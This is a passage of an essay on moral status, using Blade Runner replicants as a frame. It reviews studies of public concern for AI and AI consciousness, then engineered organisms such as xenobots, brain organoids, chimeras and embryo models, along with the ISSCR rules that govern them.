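*Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) examines which features of an AI make people care about it. In a conjoint experiment, 1,163 people read descriptions of AIs that varied in 11 features and judged how wrong it would be to harm them. By varying the combinations of features, Ladak and colleagues could estimate how much each one affected these judgments.

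All 11 features tested raised moral concern. The largest effects came from a humanlike physical body and four social abilities (expressing emotions, recognising them, cooperating and making moral judgments). Replicants have the body and, when they choose, the abilities. The body's effect would worry a philosopher who thinks sentience is what matters, because the public would probably object less if a manufacturer put a mind that suffers into a metal cabinet with no face.

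People do not always feel more moral concern for humanlike machines than for animal-like ones. In the 2023 AIMS survey, Pauketat and colleagues asked how much moral concern people felt for 11 kinds of AI. People felt about as much concern for humanlike shop robots as for animal-like companion robots and exact digital copies of animals, and the differences were not significant.

People can judge two beings that look the same very differently if they believe one is human and the other is a robot. *AI Prejudice is on the Rise*, a blog post by the AI rights campaigner mvaleadvocate, describes experiments that De Freitas and colleagues published in 2025. In one, everybody saw the same photograph of a woman working in a pharmacy. The researchers told some participants that she was human and others that she was an advanced humanoid robot, and changed nothing else. On traits such as consciousness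 and having a soul, the "human" scored almost 9 out of 10 and the "robot" less than 2, though the post gives only rounded scores. In another experiment, the robots were indistinguishable from humans, and the gap seemed to depend on whether people thought of the being as biological. This link is statistical, so it can't prove that beliefs about biology caused the gap.

This suggests that viewers do not sympathise with replicants only because human actors play them. Viewers who saw Ryan Gosling's face but believed K was a machine might sympathise with him far less. The film shows K bleeding, which may evoke as much sympathy as his expression does.

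### The artificial colleague and the ant

*Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports five experiments in which 3,455 participants imagined dealing with future AI systems indistinguishable from humans in behaviour, appearance and functioning. On average, they thought such a system would be about as conscious as an ant, and far less conscious than a chimpanzee or a human.

mvaleadvocate describes one of the scenarios, which is set in the year 2200. Participants imagined an hour-long video call with Emma, a new colleague who is an AI, and then rated her alongside a human, a chimpanzee and an ant. According to the blogger, 44% thought that AI could never have feelings and another 31% were unsure, and the most common explanation was that Emma is not alive.

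Participants rated how conscious the beings were, not how much protection they deserved, and they rated the AI about as conscious as an ant. The blogger's headline, that an ant gets more consideration than an artificial human, therefore overstates the result. The paper's abstract describes the AI only as behaving, looking and functioning like a human, which leaves open whether it has experiences. It does not support the blogger's claim that the scenario had already told participants that Emma could feel. Participants who doubted that the AI had experiences were taking one side of the philosophical dispute about K's zombie double, not contradicting what they had read.

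Many participants gave the more advanced systems very low ratings and many others gave them very high ones, so the average of "about as conscious as an ant" may describe hardly anyone's opinion. Ratings rose when experts said that the system was conscious, when the participant formed an emotional connection with it, when it had a physical body, and when it was an exact digital copy of a human brain.

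How researchers ask about consciousness can change the result considerably. Clara Colombatto of the University of Waterloo says that for most of the public "AI consciousness is already a reality", because most people she surveyed thought that systems like ChatGPT had at least some degree of it. But when the representative 2024 AIMS survey asked whether sentient AIs already exist, only 17% said yes, 45% said no and 38% were not sure. People who suspect that a chatbot might have some slight conscious experience can say so on a scale, but may hesitate to answer yes.

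None of these studies measures attitudes to replicants. If people discount Emma mainly because she isn't alive, K should do much better, since he is flesh and blood. He also has a body, which raised ratings in two of the studies. But this is a prediction, and being grown in a factory might put people off nearly as much as being made of silicon.

### Birth and fertility

The being's history had the largest effect in *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*. Participants gave higher ratings to an AI that had gradually changed from a human into an AI while keeping its memories and other psychological traits. Schwitzgebel and Garza's argument about replacing a brain part by part relies on the same intuition. K has human memories but was never the human who lived them, so participants would presumably rate him lower than an AI that had once been human.

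That experiment comes closest to testing whether a being's origin matters, but it compares a former human with an AI that was never human, rather than a being that was born with one that was manufactured. Lima, Ladak and their colleagues did not compare born and manufactured beings either, and they did not vary whether a being could have children. Their results therefore cannot show whether Joshi is right that a replicant birth would change what people believe.

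Researchers could easily run a direct test by describing a humanlike worker to four groups of people and asking whether a company may own her. Her body, abilities and feelings would stay the same, and the descriptions would differ only in whether she was born or made and whether she was fertile. If the public shares K's view, people should object more to owning the born worker, whether or not she is fertile. If the rebels have judged the public correctly, fertility should make people object more even when the worker was made. The researchers would have to say that the manufactured worker is made of living tissue. Otherwise, participants might imagine her as a machine, and the results would partly measure the prejudice that counted against Emma.

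Such an experiment would show whether birth and fertility affect people's sympathy, but not whether they should.

### What a majority can settle

In 1958, 4% of Americans told the polling company Gallup that they approved of marriage between black and white people. By 2021, 94% did. The 1958 figure was never evidence that such marriages were wrong, and most people now think it reflected prejudice. A large majority against rights for AI could also reflect prejudice, whatever its size.

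As with slavery, the comparison is limited, because nobody had good reason to doubt that those couples had feelings and plans, whereas there are good reasons to doubt that a chatbot does. Past prejudice shows that majorities can be wrong about who matters morally, but not that they are wrong about AI. People would also be mistaken to mourn a program that felt nothing, no matter how many of them did so.

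Lima and colleagues' fourth set of cards used a version of this comparison, reminding participants that women, slaves and children have had fewer rights than other people. It was the least effective of the four, moving opinion by only 0.13 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that participants didn't connect the past neglect of human rights with artificial beings, since the cards never mentioned anything nonhuman. Participants may instead have seen the connection and rejected it, because they thought artificial beings were things and so quite different from people who had been treated as things.

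*What will society think about AI consciousness?* (Caviola, Sebo and Birch, 2025) draws on attitudes to animals to argue that psychological, social and economic factors shape what people believe about conscious AI. An experiment that mvaleadvocate attributes to De Freitas and colleagues may show one such factor. All the participants read about robots that were physically and mentally indistinguishable from humans, but one group also read that the robots die from overwork in dangerous conditions. That group rated the robots as less able to understand that anyone was harming them. Dying from overwork isn't evidence of a weak mind, so the most likely explanation is that participants found the work easier to accept if they believed the robots didn't understand it. Slaveholders had a much stronger motive to think this way, and so would anyone in 2049 whose comforts depended on replicants.

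Polls also leave out the beings whose status is in question. Enslaved people in Virginia had views about whether anyone could own them, and Elizabeth Keye went to court over hers, but a survey of the colony's voters would have missed those views. The 2026 pollsters reasonably didn't interview chatbots, whose answers would mostly reflect their training. A pollster in 2049 would have more reason to interview replicants such as K, but would have to decide whether to count their answers.

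## Engineered living things that already exist

The living things that laboratories have engineered so far include clusters of frog cells, pieces of human brain tissue, animals with some human cells, and structures that resemble very early embryos. None of them can reason or make plans as a person does, so none is a candidate for full rights, and they cannot be used to determine where the threshold for those rights should be. Most adult humans can reproduce, can suffer and have human biology, and Rachael seems to have all three properties. But biologists have now made living things with only one of them, and regulators have had to choose which property matters.

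### Frog cells that gather more frog cells

Xenobots are clusters of living cells from embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis*. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, took cells from day-old embryos and, without altering their genes, left them in weak salt water. Over five days the cells stuck together and became a sphere of about 3,000 skin cells. The sphere swam using tiny beating hairs on its surface and lived for ten to fourteen days on the yolk it started with.

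The researchers put twelve spheres in a dish with about 60,000 loose frog stem cells. As the spheres swam, they pushed some of the loose cells into piles. A pile of at least fifty cells could develop into another swimming sphere. The researchers moved these new spheres to a fresh dish with more loose cells, where they could do the same. No new spheres formed in dishes that contained only loose cells, so the swimming produced them.

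The process soon stops. In four of five trials the original spheres produced one generation, and in the fifth they produced two. The offspring became fewer and smaller until they could no longer swim. Kriegman and colleagues then searched for a better shape in simulation, using an evolutionary algorithm, a program that repeatedly modifies its best designs. One of the best shapes was a C, whose opening collects more cells. When the researchers sculpted real clusters into that shape, three trials lasted two, three and four generations. A fungal infection cut short the two-generation trial.

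Xenobots reproduce only in a loose sense. The parents contribute no cells to their offspring, which are made of loose cells from other embryos. In this respect, a xenobot is more like a replicant working on Wallace's assembly line than like Rachael giving birth. The offspring of the C-shaped clusters were ordinary spheres, so they did not inherit the better design.

Kriegman and colleagues hope that such clusters could do useful work as they multiply. In their simulation, a swarm bumped pieces of wire together and switched on lights, and the total number of lights grew with the square of time. Wallace wants something similar, a workforce that reproduces. Few people would call a xenobot a slave, because there is no sign that it can feel anything. It has no nerves, and it swims because the hairs on its surface beat spontaneously. A few biologists suspect that even cells without nerves have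 some form of experience, but that would apply equally to human skin cells.

An animal-care committee at Tufts University approved the experiment's use of animals. Such committees in the United States oversee research on vertebrates, so their oversight depends on the species that supplies the cells, and it protects the frogs rather than the xenobots.

### Adding nerves, or using human cells

Coghlan and Leins, in *Living robots*, doubted that xenobots were organisms, mainly because xenobots don't maintain themselves as organisms do. They also noted that xenobots could not reproduce, but they were writing before the replication experiment. They warned that later versions with nervous systems might become sentient.

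In *Engineered Living Systems With Self-Organizing Neural Networks*, Fotowat, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) later placed immature nerve cells inside frog tissue before it closed into a sphere. The cells matured into working neurons and sent out fibres, some reaching towards the surface. These "neurobots" moved in more complex ways than clusters without neurons, and genes involved in vision became more active in them. They lived for nine or ten days. It is unclear how much the neurons contributed to the movement, since neurobots with more nerve growth did not move in more complex ways.

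Having some neurons doesn't show that a neurobot feels anything, but it removes the simplest reason for being sure that it doesn't. A rule based on sentience would require researchers to watch a neurobot more closely than a xenobot, while a rule based on the source species would treat them the same.

Other biobots have human cells but no nerves. *Motile Living Biobots Self-Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* describes swimming clusters that formed from the windpipe cells of adult donors, and reports that these cells had unaltered human genomes and had spent decades in the donors' airways. The clusters are human in the biological sense, but they have no better claim to rights than a fingernail. Their origin matters mainly to the donors, who have a say in what researchers do with their cells.

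### Brain organoids

An organoid is a small three-dimensional piece of tissue that researchers grow from stem cells to imitate part of an organ. A brain organoid contains human neurons that signal to one another. It cannot reproduce, and it cannot act unless somebody connects it to a machine. Ethicists still worry far more about brain organoids than about xenobots, which can reproduce, because brain tissue produces experience in us. Lavazza and Reichlin (2023) put the possible emergence of sentience first among three sets of reasons for moral concern about brain organoids.

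A reaction to a stimulus is weak evidence of feeling. The Russian news report *Научат думать?* (5-tv.ru) describes an experiment in which researchers joined four organoids to imitate the pathway that carries pain signals. The tissue responded to capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn. The neuroscientist Lucia Melloni points out that cells can transmit such signals without being conscious.

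Another difficulty is that researchers use the word "sentience" in different ways. *Navigating the Ethics and Ontology of Human Neuron Microchip Biocomputers* (Blog of the APA, 2025) describes how researchers at Monash University connected human and rodent neurons to a chip and had them play the video game Pong. They concluded that the system met formal criteria for sentience. Those criteria were about adapting to incoming signals, and adapting does not show that winning or losing felt like anything to the cells.

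Nobody can ask an organoid what it feels, but Melloni thinks it is still possible to test whether one has a mind (Weiler, 2026, *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen*). She and Stanislas Dehaene, a neuroscientist in Paris, have proposed eight tests of varying difficulty. According to 5-tv.ru, they start from the observation that someone who repeatedly hears "ba-ba-ba-ba-bu" comes to expect the final "bu" and notices if a fifth "ba" comes instead. Researchers would give an organoid patterns of electrical pulses, change the pattern and measure whether its activity responds to the change.

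Checking whether an organoid detects a broken pattern is like the Voight-Kampff test, because both involve inferring a mind from a reaction. In humans, noticing a broken pattern may involve conscious perception, but a simple program can detect one too. The inference is stronger for an organoid than for a program because an organoid's neurons are human, though it lacks the rest of a brain. Even if an organoid were conscious of a pattern, it might not feel pleasure or pain.

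The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) publishes guidelines that serve as an international benchmark for this work. Its *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025) exempts organoids in a dish from specialised ethical review because there is no biological evidence that they are conscious or perceive pain, but it doesn't require anyone to check for either. *Brain organoids and brain disease organoids model* (2026) reports that China's national guidelines, issued in 2025, require researchers to check for consciousness by several methods.

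British guidance may also become more specific. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* (2026) recommends that British regulators, funders and scientists agree on a definition of sentience for organoids. Contributors to that work accept, in the Progress Educational Trust's *Securing an ethical future for research using neural organoids*, that organoids currently show none of the biological complexity associated with sentience, but they want guidance before that changes. This is more cautious than waiting for proof of sentience, though it would give organoids no rights.

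### Growing human organs in pigs

A human-animal chimera is an animal with some human cells. One reason to make chimeras is to grow organs for transplant by a method called blastocyst complementation. For example, researchers edit the genes of a pig embryo so that it cannot form a liver. They turn a patient's skin cell into stem cells that can become any tissue, and inject these into the embryo when it is a blastocyst, an early hollow ball of cells. The human cells can then form a liver without competition from the pig's own cells. If the pig developed normally, surgeons could eventually transplant its liver into the patient.

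The human cells may also end up elsewhere in the pig. In an article in Pursuit, Savulescu raises the possibility of an animal that looks like a pig but has a fairly human brain. He calls such a chimera "a kind of organ replicant". He thinks its mental states, like those of the replicants in the *Blade Runner* films, should determine how people treat it, including whether they may take its liver.

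Savulescu's principle is sound, but the films make it look easier to apply than it is. K looks human and can talk, whereas Savulescu admits that a chimera's mind would be extremely difficult to assess because it would have no language. The principle also doesn't give every chimera a higher status than ordinary animals. A pig with a human liver and an ordinary pig's mind would have the same status as other pigs, so anyone who objected to killing it would also have to object to killing pigs for food.

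The ISSCR's rules for this work are based mostly on species. Researchers need specialised approval before putting human stem cells into an animal embryo they intend to implant. They must proceed in stages, stopping at set points to check how far the human cells have spread, and they may not use apes as hosts. China's guidelines cap the proportion of human cells. A cap is easier to enforce than a rule about minds, but it could mislead, since a small number of human cells in the brain might matter more than a whole human liver.

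Researchers have also put human brain tissue into animals. *From Principles to Practice* (Montojo, 2026) describes a study published that September in which human brain organoids grew extensively in mice and connected with their nervous systems. A mouse can already feel, so the ethical question is whether the human tissue changes what it feels or how well it lives. For animals that receive human nerve cells after birth, the ISSCR wants review committees to have baseline data on normal animals and to monitor any departures from it. Of these rules, this comes closest to Savulescu's principle because it focuses on how the animal is doing.

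ISSCR rules bar researchers from breeding chimeras with each other if the animals' human cells could form eggs or sperm. The society doesn't consider human eggs or sperm in a laboratory animal a significant ethical concern if the animal doesn't breed. The obvious worry is that two mice could conceive a human embryo. Fertility therefore matters under this rule because of what the offspring might be, and it doesn't raise the parents' status, whereas Freysa expects Rachael's pregnancy to raise the status of replicants.

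### Embryos made without eggs or sperm

Researchers can also assemble stem cells into structures that imitate an early human embryo, without an egg or sperm. According to Progress Educational Trust's *ISSCR Embryo Models Working Group summary of findings and recommendations*, researchers developed these embryo models partly because most countries prohibit growing human embryos in the laboratory for more than fourteen days.

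Some stem-cell-based embryo models imitate only part of an embryo and lack the cells that would help to form the placenta. Others are more complete, and in 2023 a team in Israel reported models that resembled an embryo about fourteen days after fertilisation. But a model that resembles an embryo at one stage can't necessarily develop into a baby. Progress Educational Trust's *Developing an international framework for stem-cell-based embryo models* argues that because current models have only limited potential to develop, they should not count as human embryos in biology or in law.

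In August 2025, the ISSCR updated its guidelines for these embryo models (ISSCR, 2025). It dropped the distinction between "integrated" and "non-integrated" models, which had depended on how much of the embryo they imitated. Every three-dimensional model now needs a scientific justification, a defined endpoint and appropriate oversight. The society kept its ban on putting a model into a human or animal uterus, and added a ban on growing one outside the body to the point where it might survive as a baby.

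For real embryos, the ISSCR's normal limit is fourteen days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first. The streak is a line of cells that marks where the body will form. The ISSCR would allow local reviewers to consider a longer period if the public broadly supported this and the law permitted it. An embryo model has no date of fertilisation and may skip stages, so the society expects each project to set its own time limit, based on the stages of development it is studying.

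Neither limit depends on whether the embryo or model has a mind. In *Blade Runner 2049, Parfit and Identity*, a longer version of his article, Savulescu draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival is the continuity of someone's mental life. Savulescu infers that ending the life of a human organism without mental states is not wrong, and says this supports allowing the destruction of embryos. A reader commenting under the article correctly objects that this doesn't follow, because even if mental continuity matters, there could be other reasons not to kill an organism. But someone who gives such a reason still has to explain how a being that has never felt anything could have interests of its own.

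### Applying the rules to replicants

The table compares the four cases with a human embryo in a laboratory. The last column gives the property that the main restriction or exemption depends on.

| Case | Can it reproduce? | Can it feel? | Human cells? | Property the rule relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xenobot | For a few generations, if researchers supply cells | No sign of it | No | Species |
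| Brain organoid | No | No evidence so far | Yes | Sentience |
| Human-animal chimera | Possibly, but the ISSCR restricts breeding | Yes, once the host animal can | Some | Species |
| Embryo model | No | No sign of it | Yes | Viability |
| Human embryo | No | No sign of it | Yes | Days of development |

Regulators can use different properties because their rules have different purposes. A limit on days or viability stops researchers before there is a baby, while a rule about sentience protects something that may already be able to suffer. Species is a convenient way to decide which committee should review a project. None of these rules was meant to identify persons, and most would not help decide whether K is one. He is an adult, can evidently survive and gives every sign of feeling, but people would still dispute whether he belongs to our species.

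The guidelines might, however, have prevented K from existing. If Wallace's company grew replicants from embryo models, it would break the ISSCR's ban on growing such models to viability, which covers commercial work as well as research. The ban resembles Schwitzgebel and Garza's advice not to create beings of uncertain status, though it also rules out beings whose status would be clear. A professional society's guidelines are not law, and somebody might ignore them. If the result were a healthy baby, the fact that her makers broke the rules would not give anyone a right to own her.
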